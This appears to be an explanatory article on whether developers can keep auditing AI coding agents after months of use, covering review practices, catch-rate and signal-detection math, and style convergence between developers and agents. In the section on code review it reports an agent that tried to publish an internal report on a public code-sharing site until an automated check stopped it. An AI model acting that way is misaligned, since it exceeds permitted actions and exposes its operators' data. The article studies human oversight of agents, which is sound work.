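# Can Developers Still Audit a Coding Agent After Months of Working Closely With It?

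## What it means to audit a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task described in ordinary language, plans an approach, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are prominent examples. Earlier AI coding tools suggested a few lines at a time, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. An agent may work for hours on its own and change many files. The developer who set the task is still responsible for the result, so they have to audit the agent's work by checking its code and actions for faults before those faults cause harm.

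Agents quickly became ordinary working tools. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used an agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% did so daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, reports a lower share of 59%, up from 31% a year before. Many of these people have had time to form habits. The 203 agent users surveyed in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) had worked with agents for a median of 12 months. In that time, a developer may pick up the agent's way of writing code, and the agent may take on the developer's through saved instructions. Whether that closeness makes the developer a worse auditor depends on which part of the audit it affects.

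Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects, and divided the work of supervision into seven stages. The developer first plans, writing down the goal, limits and success criteria in enough detail for the plan to serve as the agent's instructions. While the agent runs, the developer either monitors its reasoning and the commands it issues, or simply waits; one participant did other work or watched YouTube. The developer then reviews the result by reading the diff (the line-by-line listing of what changed), running tests and trying out the new feature. If something is wrong, the developer teaches the agent with another prompt or fixes the problem manually, then reviews again. Some developers also update lasting assets, such as an AGENT.md file where they record preferences, constraints and lessons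 for the agent's next task.

Finished work often reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 pull requests made by agents in mid-2025, and that one developer, working alone, usually reviewed each one. If that developer misses a fault, nobody else on the project is in a position to stop it before the merge.

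### Code review and action approval

Auditing a coding agent means checking both the code it submits and the actions it takes along the way, such as running shell commands, reading files, installing packages and contacting outside services. Reading the diff covers only the code. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent at the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped the attempt, which a reviewer could not have discovered from the report alone.

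Action approval is the decision to let an agent run a command, read a file or use another resource. In the older arrangement, the agent stops and asks the developer for permission. Wu and colleagues compared how the same developers handled action approval and code review. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, and changes to production settings without close review. These findings rely on developers' memory of how careful they were, which is a weak measure, but they are reason enough to treat code review and action approval as separate checks, since either can fail while the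 other works.

The approval prompt is also disappearing from much of this work. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a second automated system, a classifier, lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. For other work, auditing actions comes to mean setting rules beforehand and reading logs afterwards, and few developers read logs. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews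 with 17 developers, conducted a year before that survey. Most of them rarely watched an agent's logs or reasoning as it worked, and put their effort into the final output.

### Merged style

A developer and an agent have a merged style when nobody can tell their work apart by how it looks. This includes naming, layout, comments and the choice among equivalent ways of writing the same thing, none of which affects whether the code works. One way to test for merged style is to remove the authors' names from a set of changes and ask the developer who wrote each one. The closer the answers are to guesses, the more the style has merged. Merged style concerns code more than actions, since a command to delete a folder looks much the same whoever types it.

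Both the developer and the agent can move towards a merged style. Files such as AGENT.md carry a developer's preferences into every new session, and one interviewee of Dhanorkar and colleagues called the instruction file the most important asset in the arrangement. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want agents to keep a lasting memory of user preferences, and observe that for now users mostly do the adapting, by learning to phrase requests in ways agents can follow. Merged style is narrower than tidiness, because clean code can still be unfamiliar to the person reading it. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns reviewers that they have probably approved an agent's work without realising it, because the tests passed and the code was clean.

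Trust, habit and knowledge grow over the same months. Trust is the expectation that the agent will get things right. Wang and colleagues describe users readjusting their trust as they verify each output, so a run of good work can raise it even when the code looks nothing like the user's own. Habit is a routine, such as clicking through a prompt, that continues without fresh judgement. Knowledge of the project and of the agent's usual mistakes should help developers decide where to look. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt familiar with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. A study that compared a developer's first week with their sixth month could not separate the effects of trust, habit and knowledge. To isolate the effect of merged style, an experimenter would have to show comparable developers the same faults in code that differs only in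 style.

The definition also leaves open whether a merged style is harmful. Another interviewee compared code to handwriting, since people read their own much faster than anyone else's. A merged style may therefore let a developer read more of the agent's code.

### Four links

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed. In their account, detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. For a single fault in an agent's work, this means the developer must do four things in order: look at the code or action that contains the fault, notice that something there deserves a question, judge correctly that it is a fault, and refuse or correct it.

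The catch rate is the share of the faults present that the auditor finds, here counted as found only if the auditor also acts. It is the product of four conditional probabilities:

catch rate = P(look) × P(notice, given look) × P(judge correctly, given notice) × P(act, given correct judgement)

Each factor is measured only on the faults that made it through the previous link, so the factors can be multiplied even when the links influence one another. If every link is 0.9, the catch rate is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Of 100 faults, the developer objects to about 66, and the other 34 are escaped faults, meaning faults that pass the audit. If looking alone falls to 0.5, the catch rate is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, and 64 faults escape. A developer who looks at only half the faults will miss at least half, however well they do at the other links. A researcher who hands participants a page of code and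 asks them to find the bug sets the first link close to 1, and so cannot learn whether they would have opened the file at work.

Complacency would weaken the looking step of an audit. The term means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Developers may also look less because there is too much code to read, whatever their attitude. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that agents made writing code fast while human reading speed stayed the same. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

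Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, could make a developer less likely to look at the agent's work or less likely to notice problems in it. For example, a developer may look at the hundredth prompt without taking in its content. If readers normally stop at code that looks odd, the merging of the developer's and agent's coding styles would also make problems harder to notice. The hardest problems to notice are silent defects, which pass the visible tests and give no outward sign.

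A developer can also read the faulty line, think about it, and approve it. This can happen when errors are correlated, meaning that the agent and the auditor tend to make them on the same tasks, perhaps because both misread the specification in the same way. Tests offer little protection when the agent wrote them, because code, tests and expected outputs that derive from one interpretation can be "mutually consistent and jointly wrong" (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026). Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, would also damage the developer's judgement, and probably their ability to notice faults.

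A developer may also let a small fault go to avoid another review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after every requested fix they had to review the code all over again, because the agent might have changed other places as well. A developer could make this decision without any of the months-long changes just described, though growing trust could make it easier.

### Sensitivity and threshold

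A developer who objected to every change would have a catch rate of 1 but be useless as an auditor. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people check AI output must also count objections to correct material, because scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion. Signal detection theory is the usual tool for measuring both. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people overseeing AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

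Suppose that every change gives the developer some impression of wrongness. Sound changes produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions around a low average, faulty changes produce a similar spread around a higher one, and the two overlap. The developer objects whenever the impression passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the auditor tells faulty work from sound work. In the basic model, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets it out, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how much suspicion it takes before the auditor objects, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If H is the share of faulty changes that draw an objection and F the share of sound changes that do, then

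d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5, z(0.31) is about −0.5, and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher c means the developer objects less readily.

| Auditor | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
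| Later, with lower sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both later cases, the developer has gone from catching 69% of faulty changes to catching half. The developer with the higher threshold can still tell good work from bad as well as before, but needs more evidence before objecting and so raises fewer false alarms. The developer with lower sensitivity catches fewer faults while raising as many false alarms as before. For this developer, c rises to 0.25 only because the two averages have moved closer together, shifting the midpoint between them. The level of suspicion at which this developer objects has not changed. Making it easier to object might help someone whose threshold has risen, but it would do little for someone who no longer sees the fault.

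Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a developer audits. If ten of a hundred changes are faulty, the developer at first judges 69 changes correctly and misses about three faults. With the higher threshold, the developer judges about 81 correctly, because most changes are sound and fewer of those draw objections, but misses about five faults. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an escaped fault does compared with a needless objection. If agents improve and faults become rarer, raising the threshold somewhat is reasonable. The developer becomes complacent by raising it further than the error rate and the stakes justify.

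*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which only the threshold moved, although the overseers were AI models, not people. Five models judged recommendations that came with accounts of how the work was done, some more detailed than others. The contrary evidence was always shown, and the models caught at least 99% of the errors whatever the account. More detail made the models more likely to reject recommendations, and the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%.

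Sensitivity and threshold do not correspond exactly to the four links. If the developer from the top row of the table remains just as able to spot faults but approves half of all changes unread, H and F both halve, to about 0.35 and 0.16, and the formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.6 and a c of 0.7. By these measures the developer has become both less perceptive and more lenient, although the only change is how often they looked. A study therefore has to record looking separately, for instance by logging which files the developer opened. Tests with few faults cause another problem. A developer who catches all five faults in a test has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The common correction adds half a fault to the hits and one to the total, giving 5.5/6, or 0.92.

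### Reading an approval rate

Companies and researchers can easily count how often developers approve an agent's work. If the share rises over several months, it is tempting to conclude that developers have stopped checking, or that the agent has earned its approvals. The number supports neither conclusion. With p as the share of changes that are faulty,

approval rate = p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

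If 20 of every hundred changes are faulty, the developer in the top row of the table approves 61% of changes and misses about six faults. If the agent improves until only five changes in a hundred are faulty, and the developer's auditing stays the same, approval rises to 67% and between one and two faults escape. If the agent instead stays the same and H falls from 0.69 to 0.40, approval also rises to 67%, but 12 faults escape. Someone who saw only the approval rates could not tell whether the agent had improved or the developer's auditing had got worse.

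Measuring an auditor's catch rate, unlike an approval rate, requires knowing which changes were faulty. One way to know is to plant a fault on purpose, called a seeded fault, and see whether the auditor notices it. Anthropic has published both rates for action approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may only mean that most commands are harmless. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and this catch rate was lower late in a long session than early on. Anthropic was making the case for its own automated check, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at stake, so the figure may not carry over to developers at their jobs.

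## How a developer's style and an agent's style converge

To test directly how agents move towards a developer's style, researchers have changed a model's input and compared its outputs. The evidence on whether developers move towards their agents' style comes mainly from statistics on large collections of public code, which cannot show whether any particular person has changed.

### How existing code shapes what an agent writes

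Without guidance, language models write code in a recognisable style of their own. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) compared code from five models with human solutions to the same tasks and found 24 types of stylistic difference, especially in formatting and in how statements and expressions were constructed. The five models were similar to one another in style. According to *Learning to Commit* (2026), maintainers of complex projects routinely reject working pull requests from agents because the code feels "alien", as if its author had never read the project.

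An agent departs from its default style because of what is in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window. The program around the model first loads any standing instructions and saved notes. The developer then describes the task, and the agent searches the project and opens files, which adds their contents to the context. The model writes new code a small piece at a time, and everything already in the context affects which piece is likely to come next. If the open files contain functions called `load_user` and `load_order`, the model becomes more likely to write `load_invoice` than `fetchInvoice`. Once the developer accepts that function, the agent may open it in a later session as one more example to follow, even though the model itself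 has not changed.

A coding agent does not always follow existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) treats that code as one of three competing influences, along with the agent's own defaults and the purpose of the new task. It also notes that the choice and order of examples in the context affect what a model does.

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models follow code they are shown. The researchers took human solutions submitted to the programming-contest site Codeforces before 2020, when language models had little influence on how people wrote code. Six models solved the problems from the description alone, then again with an accepted human solution that they were told to analyse and revise. The researchers compared the words in each result with those in the human solution using cosine similarity, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same words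 in the same proportions. In Python, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.27 when writing from scratch and between 0.50 and 0.85 when given the human solution. In C and C++, the ranges were 0.28 to 0.32 and 0.53 to 0.80. The size of the increase varied widely between models. In Python, GPT-4.1 went from 0.25 to 0.50, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.23 to 0.85.

Part of this similarity is copying, since the models were given a finished answer and told to revise it. A developer who asks for a new feature gives the agent nearby code to imitate but no solution to revise, so the agent probably matches the existing style less closely than these models did.

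The models may also have adopted the human's method. Xu and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for algorithm names and compared them with the labels Codeforces gives each problem. When the models had a human solution, their reasoning mentioned algorithms outside the problem's labels less often in 11 of 12 combinations of model and programming language. For GPT-4.1 in C and C++, the share of problems with such a mention fell from 50% to 28%. Xu and colleagues conclude that most models tend to imitate and refine a solution when they have one. Counting algorithm names is a crude way to study reasoning, but the result is consistent with the similarity scores.

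### Rules files and memory

Developers can also write their preferences down in rules files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories, 26.3% of which contained agent instructions. People had edited four in five sets of these instructions after creating them.

Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied what developers put in rules files for Cursor, an AI code editor. They collected 1,876 files from 401 open-source repositories, classified the lines from 30 repositories by hand, and had a language model classify the rest. The table lists some of the categories they found.

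| Subject of the rules | Share of repositories | Share of all lines |
|---|---|---|
| What the project and its parts do | 71% | 26% |
| Testing and error handling | 68% | 10% |
| Code style, including naming and formatting | 65% | 5% |
| Use of the language or framework | 64% | 6% |
| Organisation of files and folders | 59% | 4% |
| Consistency with existing patterns | 38% | 1% |
| Security | 34% | 2% |

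Most of these projects therefore give the agent some instructions on style, but many more lines describe the software. The instructions are not always the developer's own. Organisations owned 73% of the repositories, and 28.7% of all lines were exact duplicates. Jiang and Nam traced some of the duplicates to other projects, product documentation and public templates. A few files still contained conversational remarks from the language model that had apparently drafted them. An agent that follows such a file moves towards a template's style, which may not resemble the developer's.

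Jiang and Nam did not test whether the rules changed the agents' output. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents later made in real projects. The researchers generated small programs to check each instruction automatically and could evaluate 2,053 instructions this way. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant commit, 8.3% in some and 37.3% in none. Average compliance was 63.6% for instructions about implementation details and 49.2% for those about testing, a difference that remained when the researchers dropped instructions with few relevant commits. Compliance averaged 38.2% for instructions about architecture, the overall arrangement of a program's parts, but there were only 40 of these and the gap could be due to chance.

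These percentages are rough. Half the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71.3% tested the instruction correctly. Some errors overstated compliance and others understated it. The percentages also don't measure whether the instructions changed the agents' behavior. An agent told to follow Python's usual naming convention would probably have done so anyway, and Voria and colleagues had no comparison group of agents working without the instruction. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compared agents with and without context files on benchmark tasks. The four agents generally followed the instructions, testing more and exploring more of the project, but the files had no significant effect on how many tasks they completed.

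Saved memory spares the developer from writing rules. Claude Code keeps notes based on the developer's corrections and preferences, and Anthropic states that the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them load in every session. If a developer renames `fetchInvoice` to `load_invoice` and explains the preference, the agent can save a note and use the preferred form the next day. Some agents also turn review comments into rules, which matters for the errors that developer and agent share. Rules and notes make a behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it, because Claude treats both as context. Anthropic tells developers who need to block an action to use a hook, a script that runs before the agent uses a tool.

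Claude Code's memory notes belong to one working copy of a project, but other settings follow the developer from project to project. Cursor, for example, applies a user's own rules on code structure and documentation style everywhere that person works, as Koshchenko, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*. They also asked 56 professional developers to rate 33 possible settings for coding assistants, and 72.6% of the usefulness ratings were positive. The developers cared more about controlling the assistant's output than about giving it a personality. Tool features and developers' preferences are thus both moving agents towards the developer's style.

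### Whether developers write more like their agents

A developer who reads an agent's code every day might pick up its habits. Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to scientific papers from 2020 to 2025. The share of Python function names in snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores as in `max_length`, rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also grew longer. Both changes match the behaviour of the models the researchers tested, which favoured snake_case and replaced short names such as `ml` with `max_length`. C and C++ code showed fewer clear trends.

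Some of these changes had begun before language models came into wide use. Python's standard style guide also recommends snake_case for function names, so better formatting tools or more experienced contributors could have moved the figures in the same direction.

Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) examined how much naming varies across projects in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*. They sampled public GitHub repositories created between 2015 and September 2025 in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust, and extracted the names of functions, parameters and variables from each. For each of these three groups, they calculated nine features: the average number of characters, the average number of words, and the shares of names that consist of one word, have one character, have two characters, use snake_case, use camelCase (as in `maxLength`), are all capitals, or contain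 a digit. Each repository therefore has a profile of 27 numbers.

To compare profiles, Tamura and Tsugawa rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 within its language, cutting off the most extreme 1% at either end. The distance between two repositories is the ordinary straight-line distance between their profiles, extended to 27 dimensions. Naming diversity, D, is the average distance over all pairs of repositories created in the same quarter:

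D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ ‖z_r − z_s‖, summed over all pairs r < s

Here n is the number of repositories and z_r is the rescaled profile of repository r. In Python, D fell from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 19.7%. Two repositories would be 1.389 apart if they differed by 27% of the range on every feature, and 1.115 apart if they differed by 21%. The other five languages also had lower diversity in their latest quarters, and in several the decline became marked around 2023 and 2024. TypeScript naming had grown more diverse for years before it reversed, while diversity in JavaScript had fallen and recovered earlier. A lower D means that projects have become more alike, but it does not show which style they are approaching.

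Tamura and Tsugawa also compared repositories created in September 2025 according to whether any commit message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. The table shows the averages for three languages.

| Language | Function-name length in characters: AI tool mentioned / not mentioned | Function names in the language's prevalent form: AI tool mentioned / not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
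| Python | 16.0 / 13.7 | snake_case: 80.2% / 73.2% |
| Rust | 16.5 / 12.7 | snake_case: 77.9% / 66.0% |
| Java | 14.5 / 11.8 | camelCase: 85.6% / 77.8% |

The repositories that mention AI tools use longer names and follow their language's common naming form more closely. Function names in JavaScript, TypeScript and Go differ in the same directions. However, commit messages are a weak sign of AI use. The search matched only 4.0% of Python repositories and 0.8% of Java repositories, in a year when 31% of Stack Overflow's respondents already used agents at work. The comparison group must therefore contain plenty of AI-written code, which would make the differences look smaller than they are. A project can also match just because it connects to ChatGPT.

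The dates are approximate too. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date but analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it, from July 2025 onwards. Of the older repositories whose dates they checked, 68% had their latest commit in the same quarter they were created. The rest could include later code, possibly written with AI.

A more serious problem for both GitHub studies is that the model may have written the code itself. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any code by hand. Nobody could learn from a repository like that how its developers would write code themselves. Even a modest share of model-written code could produce the trend that Xu and colleagues found. Suppose that developers kept using snake_case for 40.7% of Python function names, and that models used it for 80%.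 If models wrote 23% of the functions, the overall share would rise to 49.7%, almost exactly the observed figure, even though no developer had changed style.

Projects have so far kept some of their local conventions. Tamura and Tsugawa built a network of about nine million GitHub users, linking two people if both had contributed code to the same repository. In every language except Rust, naming was most similar between repositories whose owners were directly linked, less similar when the owners were two links apart, and less similar still at three. This pattern continued in recent years even as overall diversity fell. Collaborators may influence one another, or they may share code, work on similar projects or have chosen each other because they already worked alike.

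Older projects show less sign of convergence. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared functions within each of 50 long-lived Java and Python projects, using snapshots from 2021, 2024 and 2026. In Java, functions added by 2024 and by 2026 were less similar to one another than those in the 2021 snapshot, on one measure of form and one of two measures of meaning. Python showed no significant change. The Java decline may come partly from the method. The study compared each function only with its closest matches, and a larger collection offers closer matches. The 2021 snapshots included every function then in the project, about ten times as many as were added in either later period. The two later collections were about the same size, and similarity did not differ significantly between them. The study covered whole functions within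 established projects, so naming could still be more uniform across new ones.

To find out whether developers themselves change, a researcher would have to follow individuals over time and collect code they write without AI. No published study appears to have done this. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in duration, with two years of activity logs from 800 developers, but its main finding concerns volume, with AI users writing substantially more code and also deleting significantly more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also followed professional engineers over time and found that their work shifted modestly towards verification. Research on how the wording of review comments drifts concerns prose, not code.

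A suitable experiment would collect developers' unaided code before they started using an agent and at intervals afterwards, and compare it with code from a similar group who did not use one. It would also need samples of the agent's default style, produced without the developer's rules or files. Otherwise, the agent's movement towards the developer's style would look like the developer's movement towards the agent's. Until someone runs such a study, it is safer to attribute a merged style more to the agent's adaptation, for which there is experimental evidence, than to the developer's.

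### Names, design choices and assumptions

Two pieces of code can be alike in how they look, how they solve a problem, or what they take for granted. Suppose a developer asks for a function to add up a customer's orders for one day. Whether it is named `total_orders` or `totalOrders` is surface style, like layout and comments. Whether it queries the database itself or calls an existing helper function is a design choice. Whether the day begins at midnight in the customer's time zone or the server's is an assumption, and the code may not show that there was a choice to make. Matching names don't show that two versions use the same time zone, and both could use the wrong one even if they look nothing alike.

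The studies above mostly measure surface features of code, and none of them measures assumptions. Tamura and Tsugawa's 27 features describe only the form of names, and Xu and colleagues' word comparisons mix names with methods. Marchezan and colleagues scored form and meaning separately. In one of their examples, two functions from the same project scored 0.8 for similarity of meaning but only 0.3 for similarity of form. Both functions contained the same test for whether a window displays images, inside code that did different jobs.

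An agent can probably learn surface style more easily than design. It can apply a naming rule as written but has to interpret an architecture rule for each new case, which may be why agents complied with fewer of the architecture rules examined by Voria and colleagues. The "alien" code described in *Learning to Commit* includes new versions of helper functions that the project already has, a mistake an agent could still make after correcting all its names.

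Assumptions are even harder to pass on, because developers seldom write them down. In the census of popular repositories, 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason. Jiang and Nam quote the rule "Cache expensive operations", which means storing their results for reuse. A developer might write that rule while thinking of data that rarely changes. An agent that has only the rule could cache account balances in code that looks exactly like the developer's own, and customers would see outdated figures. But an agent can also pick up an assumption that nobody has stated. If every function in the project uses the server's time zone, the next one the agent writes probably will too, whether or not that is right.

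These kinds of likeness would affect different steps of an audit. Similar names and layout could make the developer less likely to notice a faulty line. A shared assumption would matter later, when the developer stops to check the line but judges it by the same mistaken belief and finds nothing wrong. The test for merged style described earlier, in which developers guess who wrote each change, would not reveal shared assumptions. To look for those, a researcher could give the developer and the agent the same ambiguous task separately and compare how each resolved the ambiguity.

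## When faulty code no longer looks unusual

Someone who knows a project well may stop to check a line because it looks unlike the rest of the code. The line may turn out to be sound.

Merged style could hide faults by removing unusual-looking code as a cue, but only if faulty code normally looks unusual, reviewers respond to code that looks unusual, and an agent's faults look ordinary. Researchers have measured whether faults in human-written code look unusual and how reviewers treat changes that don't resemble the rest of a project. The evidence about agents' faults is indirect. Nobody appears to have measured whether auditors catch fewer faults as an agent's style approaches their own, so the claim that they do is still an inference.

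### Cross-entropy

Researchers call code "natural" when it is repetitive enough for a language model to predict. The model reads code as tokens, such as names, operators and brackets, and gives each one a probability p based on the tokens around it. A token's surprise is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has a surprise of 6 bits. The cross-entropy of a line is the average surprise of its N tokens:

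cross-entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token given its context)

Suppose a loop counts orders with the line `count += 1;`. The model gives `count` and `1` a probability of 1/2 each, `+=` a probability of 1/4, and the semicolon a probability of almost 1. In order, the four tokens have surprises of 1, 2, 1 and about 0 bits, so the cross-entropy, which is their average, is about 1 bit. If the developer types `-=` by mistake and the model gives that token a probability of 1/64, its surprise is 6 bits and the cross-entropy of the line doubles to about 2 bits.

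The same slip in a line of 20 tokens would add only 0.2 bits to the average, so a small fault can be hard to detect in a long line. Cross-entropy also depends on the code the model was trained on. In a project where every loop counts down, `+=` would be more surprising than `-=`.

### Faults in human-written code

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, applied this measure to ten Java projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the networking framework Netty. They searched the projects' histories for commit messages with words such as "bug" and "fix", and found 8,296 bug fixes. They treated the lines a fix deleted as faulty and the lines it added as repaired. Their model learned from the project's other files and the rest of the file being scored, so a high score meant that a line was unusual for that project.

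| | Fixes that deleted at most 2 lines | Fixes that deleted at most 30 lines |
|---|---|---|
| How far faulty lines exceeded other lines | 1.67 to 1.80 bits | 0.80 to 0.84 bits |
| How far cross-entropy fell after the repair | 1.52 to 1.62 bits | 0.53 to 0.58 bits |

A difference of 1.7 bits means that tokens in faulty lines were typically about a third as probable as those in other lines. The gap may be smaller for larger fixes because they also change ordinary lines near the fault. Three projects in C and C++ gave similar results.

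In one Netty file, a developer called `setSuccess` where the code needed `trySuccess`, which appeared three times earlier in the same file. The faulty line scored 5.96 bits and the repaired one 1.34. But another developer copied a statement containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. That statement already existed elsewhere in the project, so the model gave it a low cross-entropy, and correcting the name raised the cross-entropy by 5.75 bits. An agent that imitates nearby code could make the same kind of mistake.

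Even where the average gap was large, many sound lines were more surprising than many faulty ones. For the smallest fixes, the gap was 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, an auditor who judged lines by surprise alone would have a sensitivity (d′) of 0.56. With a threshold midway between the two averages, this auditor would object to 61% of faulty lines and 39% of sound ones. Unchanged lines outnumbered faulty ones by more than 600 to one in these projects, so the auditor would object to over 400 sound lines for every faulty line caught.

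Ray and colleagues compared cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising code is, with PMD and FindBugs, two static bug finders, which search code for known patterns of error without running it. After the researchers adjusted the scores for the kind of statement on each line, ranking lines by cross-entropy guided inspection about as well as either tool did. Using cross-entropy to order the tools' own warnings worked better than using the tools alone.

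Later researchers tried better language models without getting a much clearer signal. Lanchantin and Gao (2018), in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a neural network on Elasticsearch and found that its uncertainty per character averaged 1.58 on faulty lines and 1.52 on others. Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *CODEBERT-NT*, ranked lines from 40 Java projects by the confidence of a model trained on millions of repositories. The first faulty line came about 11 percentage points nearer the top than it would in random order, about as good as the older method.

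A commit that fixes a bug often includes unrelated edits, which Ray and colleagues could not fully remove. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, repeated the comparison on collections of bugs from which curators had excluded such edits. Faulty lines were again often less natural than sound ones, but the repaired lines were, on average, just as unnatural as the faulty ones. Only repairs to faulty checks, such as a missing test of a value, made the code significantly more natural. Automatically planted faults did not make the affected lines significantly less natural. When lines were flagged by naturalness alone, fewer than one in a hundred was faulty.

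Jiang and colleagues probably give the better account of repair, because their data were cleaner. Faults seem to occur in code that is already unusual, perhaps because it does something difficult or rare, and the code stays unusual after the fix. Noticing unusual code can therefore help a reader find the part of a change that needs care, but it seldom identifies the mistake.

How unusual code looks may not help much in finding the faults that matter most. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa et al., 2026) compared 7,128 faults that surfaced after release with the same number that developers had caught beforehand. Cross-entropy, a measure of how unusual code looks to a language model, did not significantly distinguish the two groups. The faults that escaped tended to be in older code, especially in C and C++. But the study looked at faults that escaped testing, and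 tests don't depend on how code looks, so the result is only weak evidence about human readers.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar code

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to measure how closely contributions to open-source projects on GitHub resembled the existing code. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones. Less similar changes were also more likely to receive thorough review. More experienced contributors wrote code that conformed more closely to the project.

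These correlations have other possible explanations. Newcomers write less typical code, and reviewers may examine a change closely because they don't know its author. A change can also look unfamiliar because it adds something new, which would deserve a longer discussion however it was written.

Formatting alone seems to matter less. In *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019) studied 50,092 closed pull requests in 117 Java projects. They compared the style of each changed file with its previous style on 37 criteria, such as indentation, line length and the form of names. After allowing for other factors such as the size of the change, they found that inconsistent style made a pull request slightly less likely to be merged and slightly slower to close. A language model also responds to which functions the code calls and which words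 it uses, and reviewers may have been reacting mostly to those in the changes that Hellendoorn and colleagues examined.

If unfamiliar code gets more thorough review because it is unfamiliar, an agent that matches a project's style will get lighter review for the same quality of work. The developer would then look less as well as notice less, which would weaken two of the four links in an audit. This is an extrapolation, because the reviewers in both studies were judging other people's contributions, not the output of an agent they had instructed themselves. Neither study measured whether closer review of unfamiliar code found more faults.

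### Faults in model-written code

A model writes what is probable in its context, so even its faulty code should usually look ordinary and typical of the project whose files it has read. A person who forgets a name or makes a typo may instead produce something that no model would have predicted.

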